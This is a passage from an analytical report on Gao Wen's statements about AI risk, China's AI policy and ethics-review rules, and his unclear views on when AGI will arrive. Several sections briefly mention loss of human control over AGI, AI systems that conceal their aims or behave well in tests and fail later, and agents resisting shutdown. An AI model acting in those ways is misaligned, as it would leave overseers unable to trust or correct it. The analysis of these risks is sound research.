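In the talks by Gao that survive in any detail, he names two main risks: China's dependence on foreign chips and software, and insufficient data protection. Unreliable models, harm to society and loss of human control come up mostly in papers he signed with other people. The research project behind the 2021 AGI paper put dependence on foreign chips under the same heading as machines that escape human control, though many foreign readers would consider that dependence a matter of industrial policy.

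### Two meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the AGI paper through consulting project 2019-ZD-01. The project was about the security of new-generation AI and its "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) development, meaning development that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The Academy's journal published a group of papers under the same heading in its third issue of 2021. Those papers also covered ethics, chips and software, and unmanned vehicles.

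Hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers are worth studying together. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can lose it because a hacker breaks in or because a foreign company stops supplying the software, and the second is no better for patients. A foreign supplier could also leave a backdoor in the system, perhaps because its government told it to.

But independence and protection can conflict. If the hospital replaces a mature foreign chip with a new Chinese one whose software is full of bugs, it can stop worrying about sanctions, but it may have more breakdowns for several years. A Chinese chip also doesn't make the model running on it easier to control. In 自主可控, "controllable" means controlled by China rather than a foreign supplier, so a model running on Huawei chips would still qualify if it escaped its developers' control. The AGI paper is about whether anyone can control the model.

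The chips-and-software paper belongs to the self-reliance half of the project. In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Gao Lei (not Gao Wen), Fu Yongquan and colleagues set national goals for 2025 and 2035. They want more research funding, open-source AI platforms and a rebuilt industrial base. Their abstract cites faster development, better industry and higher productivity as the reasons, and mentions no attack or accident. The project's "security" heading therefore also covered ordinary industrial policy.

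The paper on unmanned vehicles is closer to what an English reader would expect. In *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (2021), Shi Wen, Wang Kaiwen and colleagues discuss groups of machines that work together, which they expect to transform both national defence and civilian life. They think research on the security of such groups is still in its infancy. They separate "inherent" security, roughly the weaknesses of the machines themselves, from "derived" security, roughly the harm that follows elsewhere. They recommend a national testing platform but also want the government to keep simplifying its regulation of the industry.

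Gao Wen signed neither of these papers, so they show what the project covered and not what he believed.

### The ethics paper

He signed one other paper in the issue, again as last author. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao, 2021) goes through the social risks of AI and proposes ways to regulate them. The Academy funded it partly from the same project and partly from another on the ethics of engineering. The dangers it describes are much more familiar than those in the AGI paper, and many had already happened.

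The three authors treat data as a problem for the state, companies and individuals. Data is so easy to move and copy that regulators struggle to track it. Outside attackers steal it, companies protect their servers badly, and traders sell personal details that people never agreed to share. As more industries connect their equipment to networks, the authors say, a cyberattack can also hit physical infrastructure. They also cite PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, so the intruders they worry about include foreign intelligence agencies.

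They list rights citizens might have over their data, such as owning it and knowing who is collecting it, and observe that so many firms now handle the same data that nobody can easily tell whose it is. They call for somebody to settle such disputes but don't propose a rule for doing so.

Liu Lu, Yang and Gao argue that an algorithm's calculations aren't necessarily objective. Developers choose what a program is for and which data it learns from, so their prejudices can get into the program, which may then amplify them. Even the designers can't always explain how a program reached a result. The AGI paper also warns about systems that nobody can explain, and both papers mention attacks on what a model perceives.

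They also worry about forgery. They describe faked handwriting, voices and videos, and list a "strongest fake-news generator" based on GPT-3 among the threats. This concern fits awkwardly with Gao's promotion of PanGu as fully open in the same year. An open model is at least as easy to use for writing fake news, since its developers can't cut off a user who has a copy.

The rest of the list covers jobs, hacking and virtual reality. The authors expect digital technology to create jobs in the long run, but think many people with outdated skills will have trouble finding new ones. They worry about hackers taking over cameras and children's monitors. They also cite the Stanford prison and Milgram experiments as proof that virtual reality can change how people behave, although neither experiment originally used it.

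The ethics paper discusses a modest form of loss of control. It attributes some car accidents to exaggerated claims about driver-assistance systems, combined with drivers who stopped paying attention to the road. It also describes a 2019 air accident in which a flight computer had faulty data and the pilots couldn't take back control. The machines in these accidents were badly designed or trusted too much, but had no aims of their own.

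The ethics paper does not discuss the kind of system that the AGI paper is about. It cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that researchers drew up in 2017, for the view that AI should respect human dignity and rights, but leaves out the list's requirement for strict safety and control measures on AI that can improve itself. The ethics paper mentions lethal autonomous weapons twice but makes no specific proposal for them.

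Gao had just put his name to a whole paper about self-improving AI in the same issue and had no need to cover the subject twice, so its omission here does not show that he thought it unimportant.

Many of the remedies aim to avoid regulating too hard. Liu Lu, Yang and Gao fear that strict laws would put off start-ups, and they like the "regulatory sandbox", in which officials let a firm try a new product under lighter rules while they watch the risks. They want room for the public to argue about AI, because experts might otherwise misjudge the dangers. They also want China to help write international rules, partly to win opportunities for Chinese companies. Their most practical proposal is a system of ethics committees at the national level, in individual industries and inside research institutions.

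### What ethics review covers

In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Engineering, approved trial measures on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). The measures took effect on 1 December and made ethics committees inside research institutions compulsory for much AI work.

In November, just before that date, Gao published an article on ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, titled 科技伦理审查为科技向善保驾护航 (roughly, "Ethics review keeps technology on course for good"). The title endorses review, as expected from a member of an academy that had helped issue the rules, but it names no risk. The rules themselves give a better idea of what their supporters endorse.

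Under the measures, an organisation that does AI research in an ethically sensitive area must have a review committee of at least seven people, including scientists, experts in ethics and law, and some members from outside the organisation. The project leader submits a plan that describes the risks, how the team will limit them, and what it will do in an emergency. If the project involves data and algorithms, the committee checks that the team will follow the laws on data security and personal information. It also checks that the models are fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable. Two-thirds of the members present must agree to the decision, normally within 30 days, and the committee reviews the project again about once a year.

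Some research needs a second review by outside experts. After the organisation's own committee gives preliminary approval, the local government or the ministry in charge of the industry appoints a panel of at least five people from outside that committee. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The committee then makes the final decision and must check the project about every six months instead of every twelve. Researchers can skip the panel if the state already licenses the work and considers ethics when doing so.

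The ministry's list for expert re-examination has seven entries. Most of the others concern biology, but three bear directly on AI:

- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where there are risks to safety or health.

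The introduction to CSET's English translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* describes the second entry as AI models that "can manipulate public opinion". A chatbot with millions of users could easily come under it. A program that changed patients' drug doses without asking a doctor would come under the third entry.

The list doesn't include AI systems that design their own successors, the central concern of the AGI paper. A laboratory could build one without going to an outside panel, unless the system also influenced public opinion or made dangerous decisions. The laboratory's own committee might still refuse permission because the system wasn't controllable, but the measures don't define "controllable", so the committee would have to work out how to test for it.

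Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that on 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules specifically for AI. An earlier draft required companies and universities to have or hire a committee to confirm that their AI wouldn't endanger lives or undermine the party-led social order, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Protecting people and protecting the party are both reasons for review, as in 2023.

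### Which risks come up again

The table sorts the risks by kind, and separates what Gao presented himself from what he co-signed.

| Risk | Presented by Gao himself | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign chips and software | Speech, May 2019; slides, October 2019 | None in the 2021 ethics paper |
| Leaks and misuse of data | Slides for AI for Good, 2021 | Ethics paper, 2021 |
| Unreliable or attackable models | None found | AGI and ethics papers, 2021; ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper, December 2021 |
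| Ethical and social harm | Article on ethics review, November 2023 | Ethics paper, 2021 |
| Loss of human control | Lectures that Sheehan mentioned in 2024 | AGI paper, 2021 |

Gao has been most specific about foreign dependence, with his 2019 figures on American chip firms and his worry about GitHub. The later American controls on his own laboratory suggest that he was right to take the possibility seriously. (It is also the risk whose remedy, more Chinese technology, would most help Pengcheng.)

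His interest in data security also has a practical side, since he raised it in a talk partly about sharing data. Hospitals and banks won't share their records with a laboratory that might leak them, so better security would protect people's privacy and also give Gao's laboratory more data to train on.

Several of the other entries come from a single year. The AGI and ethics papers share a project, a journal issue and a last author, so two mentions of the same risk in them aren't really independent. The Titan paper's criticism of inaccurate text is slightly better evidence that he was concerned about unreliable models, because it had a different purpose and mostly different authors.

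### Has he stopped worrying about loss of control?

The AGI paper is the only detailed statement about loss of control with Gao's name on it. The subject may no longer be one of his public concerns, or he may still have it in mind and consider it covered by official phrases such as "secure, reliable and controllable".

The first explanation, that Gao lost interest, can't be right about the years just after 2021, because Sheehan mentions later lectures by him on the same subject. It might be right about the period since. Gao's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, as the press reported it, was about linking computing centres, so one wouldn't expect it to include a warning about rogue AI. Showing that he had lost interest would require a talk about the dangers of AI in which he left this one out.

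Loss of control may also never have been mainly Gao's concern. Huang Tiejun, his co-author on the AGI paper, is one of the Chinese scientists most vocal about AI safety, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* The paper could have been Huang's idea, but Gao has given several lectures on its subject, which suggests that he is interested in it himself.

Chinese usage gives the second explanation some support. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds that Chinese writers have no established definition of AI "loss of control" and generally treat it as the opposite of control. If so, anyone who asks for controllable AI is, strictly speaking, also asking for AI that doesn't get out of control.

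But people who use the phrase often mean something else by it. In July 2026 Xi called for technology that was "secure and controllable" (安全可控), at the meeting that honoured the winners of the national science awards, including Gao's laboratory. Science and Technology Daily then published a commentary on the speech, *推动科技向上向善、安全可控、造福人民* (2026). The newspaper's examples of new risks were discriminatory algorithms, the replacement of workers and leaks of private data. It complained that China still had no law dedicated to AI security, but it didn't suggest that such a law should cover machines escaping human control. Xinhua, in a shorter commentary with the same title, called AI a "double-edged sword" and gave no examples.

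Security specialists use the phrase in the same way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes an essay from a think tank with close ties to China's national security authorities. The essay discusses deepfakes, cyberattacks and even scientific discoveries that might set off a catastrophe. It repeats that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (Concordia's translation) but does not explicitly address loss of control.

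Chinese officials can name loss of control when they mean it. In January 2025, according to Concordia AI, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft plan that included new standards on loss of control and proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against it. The same month Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven most senior men, warned at Davos that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared developing AI without safety to driving on a highway without being sure of the brakes.

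Other Chinese scientists have spoken plainly about AI risk. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) interviewed Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award. Yao said AGI was arriving faster than expected and worried that, unlike traditional algorithms, it came with no theoretical guarantees. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a People's Daily commentator interviewed Yi Zeng about machines more intelligent than people and why safety should come first. The subject is clearly not forbidden, though Gao runs a large state laboratory and may prefer to be more careful.

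The official phrase is therefore very weak evidence of what Gao thinks, because scientists would use it whether they were very worried about losing control of AI or had never thought about it. As with the Chinese word for "security", only his own examples would show what he means by "controllable".

The text of one of the later lectures would be the most useful evidence, since it would show whether he was summarising Bostrom again or had formed his own view. Pengcheng's research could also be useful, though its cyber range addresses a different problem. Work on detecting hidden aims in a model, or on shutting down an AI agent that is trying to keep running, would suggest that the laboratory takes loss of control seriously, though the state might simply have assigned the work.

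A proposal that constrained Gao's own work would be more convincing. For example, he could ask the ministry to add self-improving AI to the list for expert re-examination. Pengcheng would then have to submit any such work to an outside panel.

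## What does he urge China's leaders to do?

Since the start of 2025 Gao has made at least ten policy proposals under his own name, six in a newspaper essay and four in a speech. He wants China to make its own AI chips, connect its computing centres, publish its AI models openly and give leading scientists more freedom over research money. Several of the proposals would help Pengcheng Laboratory, and none would clearly restrict what it may build.

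Most of them were also government policy before Gao proposed them, so it takes some work to find out which parts are his.

### An essay about Xi's words

On 24 February 2025, People's Daily printed Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* on page 9. It ran in a series on studying and carrying out Xi Jinping Thought, the party's official doctrine. Contributors to such a series start from the leader's statements, explain why they are right and say what should follow from them.

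The essay has four parts. Gao explains why AI matters to China, describes AI's progress around the world, picks out four trends, and ends with his six recommendations. He quotes Xi four times, twice in the introduction and once at the start of each of the last two parts.

He also borrows official language without quotation marks. Huanqiu traces the description of AI as an "important driving force" of technological and industrial change to Xi's speech at the 2018 study session. In the Chinese text of the essay, which the technology news site Laoyaoba reprinted in full, Gao uses this phrase once as a quotation and three times as if it were his own. He also calls AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development. Both expressions come from the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, so quoting them as Gao's view of geopolitics misattributes them. Economic Daily's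 *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) uses both in one sentence without mentioning Gao.

Readers of the series expect official language, so none of this would embarrass a contributor. The Beijing Institute of Technology included the essay as optional reading on a list where eleven of the twelve compulsory items are speeches by Xi or reports of his activities.

### High ground or electricity?

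Gao argues that AI is urgent because technological strength is the core of national power and AI is driving the current round of technological change. This makes AI the "strategic high ground" in competition between great powers. He believes the country that takes the lead will have more say in the world, which will help keep that country stable and its people secure.

He also calls AI a general-purpose technology (通用技术), the economists' term for a technology that, like electricity, improves almost every industry. (This differs from general-purpose AI, although the Chinese words overlap.) He mentions factories, driverless cars, medical diagnosis, lessons that adapt to each pupil, and traffic control.

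These two descriptions of AI suggest different policies. If AI is high ground, China should hurry to get there first and keep its advances to itself. If AI is more like electricity, a country gains most by using it widely, and who invented it matters much less. Gao wants China to do both, but DeepSeek, his favourite example, fits the comparison with electricity better. He names it three times and praises it for cutting training costs and publishing its model. Foreign competitors can use a published model too, so publishing it gives China little strategic advantage unless the aim is to have the rest of the world build on Chinese models. Gao may well have that aim in mind, because he wants Chinese open-source projects to attract developers from everywhere.

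He says AI will create a large number of jobs and doesn't mention any that it might destroy. The ethics paper he co-signed in 2021 was more balanced. In it, he and the other signatories expected many people with outdated skills to struggle. The official press could discuss the subject. China Securities Journal, in the same 6 March 2025 issue as *“人工智能+”*, an article on AI in industry, reported agribusiness founder Liu Yonghao's suggestions of new jobs for people whose work technology might replace, such as data monitoring and equipment maintenance.

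### General AI and strong AI

Gao writes in the essay that large models "raised the curtain" on general AI (通用人工智能) and will remain the main direction for developing it for the foreseeable future. He also writes that AI worldwide is moving from weak AI to strong AI (强人工智能). In the more distant future, he expects strong AI to disrupt the whole economy, and whoever makes the breakthrough first to control what comes next.

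He doesn't define either term or give a date. But neither term appears in the official summaries of the Politburo's two AI sessions, in 2018 and April 2025, so he wasn't simply repeating what Xi had said there.

### Six recommendations

Gao asks China's leaders to:

1. concentrate national resources on core technologies, replace foreign chips and algorithms with Chinese ones, and build a self-reliant and controllable (自主可控) platform for AI research;
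2. speed up the national computing network, with a growing share of Chinese equipment;
3. support open-source models and set up national platforms for sharing AI software and hardware;
4. let demand guide research, put companies at the centre of innovation, and spread AI through industry;
5. take part in setting international standards, exchange specialists with other countries, and help Chinese firms expand abroad;
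6. build a system for governing the ethics of AI.

Gao's first and most technical recommendation is that China explore chips with unusual designs, including reconfigurable chips and chips that do arithmetic where they store data. An ordinary AI chip uses much of its time and power fetching numbers from memory. A chip that calculated inside its memory would fetch far fewer, which would be especially useful to a country short of the fastest memory. Gao doesn't say how close any of these designs is to working.

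He puts the merger of AI with new communication networks first among his four trends, ahead of computing power, large models and open source. AI would manage the networks, and faster networks would make remote medicine and groups of cooperating drones practical. Few AI scientists would have put this trend first, but networks are one of Pengcheng's official fields.

Gao has pressed for open source longer than for any other part of his programme. He raised it in 2019 and again in his slides for AI for Good, and by 2025 he was treating it as a way to win. He argues that companies that couldn't afford to train a model can adapt a published one, so more of them will use AI and more start-ups will appear. He adds that openness makes AI more transparent and easier to explain, which is only partly right. Outsiders can test a published model much more thoroughly than one behind an online service,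 but they still can't explain its behaviour by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters.

Gao names three areas in which Chinese AI faces serious challenges: theory, computing power and talent. He devotes a recommendation only to computing power. He mentions basic research in passing, as the start of a chain that leads to applications. On talent, he suggests little beyond international exchanges and AI competitions, which is surprising for a professor. Two months later, Xi asked for AI education at every stage of schooling, and for better career support and fairer assessment of people who work in the field.

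### What he says about risk

Gao turns to governance last. He wants AI to put people first and do good, and he lists four problems: data security, discriminatory algorithms, privacy and intellectual property. He urges the state to study AI's security and ethical risks in advance and keep its development "secure and controllable" (安全可控). But he also wants policy to stay flexible and leave institutions room to develop, which is consistent with the ethics paper's support for regulatory sandboxes.

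He also urges China's leaders to "regulate technology with technology". He gives no example, though a program that detects forged videos would presumably count. He calls for research on how large models work and how to control their risks, which is the closest he comes to the concerns of the AGI paper. He doesn't mention systems that improve themselves, conceal their aims or escape control.

Gao alone signed this list of AI's dangers, and it leaves out loss of control. In an essay of this kind, the omission is only weak evidence that by 2025 he no longer gave the subject priority in public.

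The genre doesn't explain everything, however. At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought risks China had never faced before. He asked officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gao's essay came first, so he couldn't have been repeating Xi. But the essay proposes nothing as concrete as an emergency response system, and its precautions are less demanding than Xi's.

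### Changing how China pays for research

Gao is also a deputy to the National People's Congress. In March 2025, the month of its annual meeting, ScienceNet ran an item headed 高文代表：发挥好人工智能的“头雁”效应 ("Deputy Gao Wen: make good use of AI's 'head goose' effect"). The headline repeats Xi's image but contains no proposal, and no fuller record of Gao's remarks has turned up.

On 13 September 2026, Gao spoke by video link to a session on AI in scientific research at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. China News Service's *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”* (2026) paraphrases four proposals for getting ahead in what he called a new research race.

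He wants scientists to stop judging research only by papers. In his "iterative" model, practical problems suggest basic questions, and the answers go back into practice and raise new questions. For example, engineers might find that training keeps failing on a very large cluster, ask mathematicians why, and test their answer in the next run. This model would suit a laboratory that builds big machines, but it could be bad for fields with no application in view, and Gao himself listed basic research as a Chinese weakness in 2019.

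He would fund research through quick grants, long-term support and prizes for solving stated problems. Quick grants would let a team follow up a surprising result without waiting for the next annual round, while long-term support would pay for work that might produce nothing publishable for years. He would also give top scientists and teams with a defined mission much more authority and far less paperwork. He knows this paperwork both as a researcher and from his years at the National Natural Science Foundation.

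The case for this freedom is that nobody can plan frontier research in detail, and paperwork takes time that good scientists could spend on research. But it is hard to decide who counts as a top scientist. People with established reputations would probably get most of the freedom, and Gao, who directs a state laboratory with dozens of academicians, would do well under almost any definition. Prizes might correct this a little, since an unknown team can win one, but only if it can afford to do the work before it is paid. In China News Service's report of the speech, Gao named no sums.

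Gao's third proposal is to link research and manufacturing more closely. China has an enormous market and makes almost every kind of industrial part, so Gao thinks it can move faster than its competitors from a discovery to an engineering test and then to mass production. In this proposal, he puts more weight on being the first to use a discovery than on being the first to make it.

Finally, he wants a national AI base for research that would combine computing clusters, large scientific datasets and automated laboratories. For example, chemists looking for a better battery material could use a model to search past results for promising compounds and predict how they will behave. Robots would make and test the best few, and the model would use the measurements to pick the next batch. Each stage already exists somewhere. A Huanqiu article from around the start of 2026 describes Panshi, a platform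 from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that researchers use in astrophysics, energy materials and mechanics. Gao's base would make such tools a national facility. Pengcheng would be an obvious candidate to host part of it.

Much of this had been in a speech that Xi gave to a national science conference in June 2024. Xi wanted reform of research funding and more autonomy for institutions and scientists. He said that many researchers still complained of heavy non-academic burdens, and that they should lose less energy to applying for projects, publishing papers and competing for prizes. He also wanted China to use its industrial base and huge market to turn laboratory samples into products. The plan to combine three kinds of funding isn't in that speech, nor is the automated laboratory. (Prizes aren't Gao's invention either, as Chinese ministries already publish lists of hard problems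 and invite teams to take them on.)

Gao may have spoken again at the Greater Bay Area Science Forum, which Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau held from 31 October to 2 November 2026, but there is no evidence that he did. Xinhua reported that four Nobel laureates and a number of well-known academicians had accepted invitations, but it didn't name him, and neither did Science and Technology Daily in its overview. People's Daily Online didn't list his laboratory among the organisers of the forum's AI session in Guangzhou.

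### Did the government follow his advice?

Each of the essay's six recommendations matches something the government or the party later did or asked for, and also something from before February 2025.

| Gao's recommendation | Earlier official position | Later official position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips and core technology | Xi's 2018 Politburo speech | Xi, April 2025: concentrate on advanced chips and basic software |
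| National computing network | "East Data, West Computing", a scheme to send computing work to western China | Politburo, April 2026: one of six national networks |
| Open-source models | 2017 plan: openness as a guiding principle | State Council, August 2025: support for open-source communities |
| AI throughout industry | "AI Plus" initiative | State Council, August 2025; government work reports, 2025 and 2026 |
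| International cooperation | Xi's June 2024 science speech | Xi, April 2025: coordinate rules and technical standards |
| Ethics and governance | 2023 measures on ethics review | April 2026 rules on ethics review for AI |

Gao recommended the "AI Plus" initiative on 24 February 2025. Nine days later the government presented its annual work report to the National People's Congress and promised to continue the initiative, with wide use of large models and support for AI phones, smart cars and robots. Gao was evidently endorsing a programme already under way, so the timing of his recommendation is little evidence that he influenced the government.

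The State Council then issued a separate document on "AI Plus", *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). It told provinces and ministries to combine AI with every part of the economy and society, and promised a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. That autumn, the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan called on China to seize the high ground in industrial applications of AI, whereas Gao had used "high ground" for AI as a whole. The March 2026 work report also covered AI agents and large-scale commercial use.

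If Gao influenced any of this, it was most likely the policy on open source. He had argued for open source since at least 2019, and the State Council gave it a section of the August 2025 document, although the summaries of Xi's two Politburo speeches on AI don't mention it. But DeepSeek had become world-famous at the start of that year with a model that anyone could download, which would have given officials a good reason to take an interest in open source even if they had never read Gao.

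## Does he regard AGI as near, distant or undefined?

Gao gave no date for AGI in any statement found between October 2018 and September 2026. The nearest thing to a forecast is in his February 2025 essay for People's Daily. There he treats general AI as something that large models have already begun, and puts the upheaval from strong AI in the more distant future. He doesn't define either term, so it takes some argument to get from the essay to "near" or "distant". (Suppose that "near" means within ten years and "distant" means more than twenty.)

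### What he has said

The table covers the occasions on which Gao addressed general or strong AI, and the Politburo lecture, where he may have.

| Date | Venue | Kind of source | What he said | Timescale or definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session | Official summary of a closed lecture | Nothing on record about general or strong AI | None |
| June 2021 | *Strategic Study of CAE* | Paper, last of seven authors | People could lose control of AGI; better weak-AI algorithms alone won't produce it | AGI has range, consciousness and values; no date |
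| Between 2021 and 2024 | Lectures | Sheehan mentions them; no text | Same subject as the paper | Unknown |
| 24 February 2025 | People's Daily | Signed essay | Large models "raised the curtain" on general AI; AI is moving from weak to strong | Disruption from strong AI comes later; no date or definition |

The word "superintelligence" appears only in the 2021 paper, which takes it from Bostrom. Accounts of Gao's 2019 speech in Guiyang, his slides for AI for Good, and press reports of his two 2026 speeches do not mention AGI. China News Service's report of the September speech, for instance, covers only his research plans.

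Eight searches for Gao's own words on AGI, six in Chinese and two in English, found no date for its arrival. They covered web pages and news but not academic preprints or recordings of lectures, so the table is probably incomplete, and he may well have given a date somewhere. One likely place is a November 2023 ScienceNet item, 人工智能如何改变我们 ("How AI changes us"). It appeared a year after ChatGPT's release, when journalists were asking many computer scientists about AGI.

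### Whose views are in the 2021 paper?

Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao wrote the paper and are listed in that order. The people listed first usually did most of the work. Some of the first few were probably students, though Liu and colleagues don't identify any. The journal's English record lists only Peking University's computer science department as an affiliation, so Gao doesn't seem to have signed as director of Pengcheng Laboratory.

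Huang appears to be the main source of the paper's ideas about how AGI will arrive. The reference list includes four of his works and none of Gao's, and the paper draws on him for both the brain-like computer and the discussion of emulating a whole brain.

Huang had been writing about this since at least 2015, when, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he argued in an article that there was no fundamental barrier to building a machine equal to the human brain, and that such a machine might improve itself recursively. He was fairly optimistic and hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people, although he admitted that humanity might meet either "angels or devils". The 2021 paper takes its route to AGI from Huang and most of its warnings from Bostrom, so very little in it can be identified as Gao's own contribution.

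*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses the paper as a stage in Huang's thinking, while Sheehan found it notable largely because of Gao's standing.

There are still good reasons not to treat it as Huang's alone. Gao went on to lecture about the subject, which a purely honorary author would have had no need to do. He also had little to gain from it in 2021. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and thinks this likelier when their interest is recent and shallow. The paper came out well over a year before ChatGPT, when warning about AGI brought less prestige. (Its shallowness in places does count the other way.)

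Gao doesn't appear to have repeated the paper's more distinctive claims under his own name. His 2025 essay mentions controlling the risks of large models, but not machine consciousness or self-improvement. It seems fair to credit him with the paper's general worry about control, but not with its theory of how AGI will come about, which matters much more for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

### Huang Tiejun in 2026

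Huang has since changed his mind about part of that theory. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* translates an interview he gave to the Chinese publication The Intellectual in 2026. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had just published a paper in *Nature* on Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video in the same way.

Huang told the interviewer that people had found a technical path to AGI in 2018, the year of the first GPT model. He said it combines the Transformer, a network design that relates every token in a passage to the others, with autoregressive training, the next-token prediction that PanGu-α's builders also used. He thinks that all intelligence uses the past to predict the future, and that this approach therefore works for any kind of data, including images and robot movements. BAAI's engineers adapted Emu3 to control a robot, and he says it matched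 models designed for robotics on a test of long manipulation tasks.

Huang also said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". If AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people can, he believes it already exists. If it must also be aware of itself, he thinks nobody has achieved it yet, or at least that the question is open. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues required consciousness, so Huang still doesn't claim that AGI has arrived by that definition.

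The change in his view is smaller than his old forecasts make it look. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that his date for AGI stayed around 2045 for years. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do, do anything they can do, and work orders of magnitude faster. That is a much higher standard than doing a wide variety of tasks, so he could consistently believe that today's models meet the lower standard and that AI won't meet the higher one until the 2040s.

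Huang has changed his mind about theory. The 2021 paper recommends basing AGI on the study of the brain and treats better theory as a foundation for making it secure. Huang now says that understanding the principles shouldn't be a precondition for building the system, and that he used to think otherwise but "liberated" himself. He argues that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and that people who insisted on a complete theory of intelligence first might not build AI in 300 years.

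This argument is good on how to build AGI but poor on how to make it safe. An aeroplane has no motive to fly well in tests and crash later, whereas Huang and Gao warned in the paper they signed that nobody could infer an AGI's future reliability from early tests. Huang no longer makes understanding a condition of progress, but he still cares about the danger. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in 2025 he said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield.

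Since Huang's public position moved this far in five years, the paper is a poor guide to what any of its authors thinks in 2026. Gao may have moved in the same direction, and a year earlier. In his slides for AI for Good, he promotes large models without calling them a route to AGI, and the 2021 paper doesn't mention language models. By February 2025 he was calling large models the main direction for developing general AI. His claim that the process of developing AGI has begun is still much weaker than Huang's claim that AGI, by a reasonable definition, is already here.

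Some of the difference comes from the occasion. The interviewer asked Huang directly how he defined AGI, and no similar exchange with Gao has been found. Huang also has an interest in his answer, because BAAI follows the path he says people have found.

### Reasons to think he expects it soon

The best evidence for "near" is Gao's sentence about large models raising the curtain on general AI. With it, he took a position on a question that divided Chinese scientists, whether language models could lead to general AI at all. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published the month before his essay, is a report on the doubters. Gao could have praised large models for their uses in factories and hospitals without mentioning general AI.

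The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when Gao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The day after his speech, his Peking University colleague Zhu Songchun told a forum there that people were wrong to equate large language models with AGI. Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (2026) reports that Zhu also called it a mistake to believe that endlessly adding data and computing power would produce intelligence. In his view, AGI must set its own goals, perceive the world through a body, carry what it learns from one task to another, and act from internal values that accord with human ethics. He said current models only fit patterns in text and can't answer "Why should I do this?"

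Gao's essay puts him closer to Huang than to Zhu on how to reach general AI. If he also shares Huang's looser definition of it, he might think it already exists in some form.

But a start is little evidence of when Gao expects AGI to arrive. He writes that large models will remain the main direction for the foreseeable future, which suggests a long period of development and is consistent with his expecting it to last thirty years. He also had a practical reason to favour large models, since clusters like his are mainly used for them.

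### Reasons to think he expects a long wait

The essay also contains the best evidence for "distant", because Gao describes strong AI's disruption of the economy as "more distant" than the changes he expects from large models. He doesn't say how many years away it is, and in an essay about what China should do now, "more distant" could mean the 2030s.

The 2021 paper's 20-year horizon for finer analysis of brains runs to 2041, and engineers would still have to build a machine from what the neuroscientists had learned. If Gao shares this timeline and thinks AGI has to wait for that research, he would expect AGI in the 2040s or later. However, his endorsement of large models in 2025 suggests that he doesn't think it has to wait, and none of his six recommendations in the essay concerns brain research.

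His other plans are less direct evidence of when he expects AGI, and they don't show much. He allows perhaps twenty years for the national computing network and wants long-term grants for scientists. China News Service reports that he also wants "intelligent tools" to speed up research, from data analysis to experiments. These plans suggest he expects human scientists to be running research for a good while yet, but a world with AGI would need even more computing power, and people who expect AGI in five years still make long-term plans.

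### An idea without a threshold

In the essay that Laoyaoba reprinted, Gao regards AI as a general-purpose technology and calls it an engine of "new quality productive forces", the party's phrase for growth that comes from advanced technology. Somebody who sees AI this way doesn't need the idea of AGI to make policy. For most of the essay, Gao writes about AI roughly as economists study electricity, by looking at how many factories used it and what for, rather than the year in which it became general.

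His recommendations fit this view. More Chinese chips, a bigger computing network and better ethical oversight would make sense to him whether AGI was five or fifty years away, or impossible. None of them takes effect when AI reaches a particular level of ability. If he proposed a policy that did, such as a rule that laboratories must stop training once a model can design its own successor, he would have to decide how to recognise that level.

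Because Gao hasn't defined AGI, anyone who assigns him a date has to choose a definition for him, and his colleagues' definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the same machines. Large models already count as AGI to some extent under Huang's looser test, but under Zhu's they don't, and making them bigger won't help. The 2021 paper requires consciousness, which might exclude a machine that could do every job in the economy. In 2018 Tan treated general AI and strong AI as the same thing.

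Gao evidently thinks that "general AI" and "strong AI" refer to something real and important. He has written that large models had opened the way to general AI, and that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in strong AI would control what followed. He hasn't published a definition of AGI, but he may have a clear one that he hasn't had occasion to give.

### What his silence is worth

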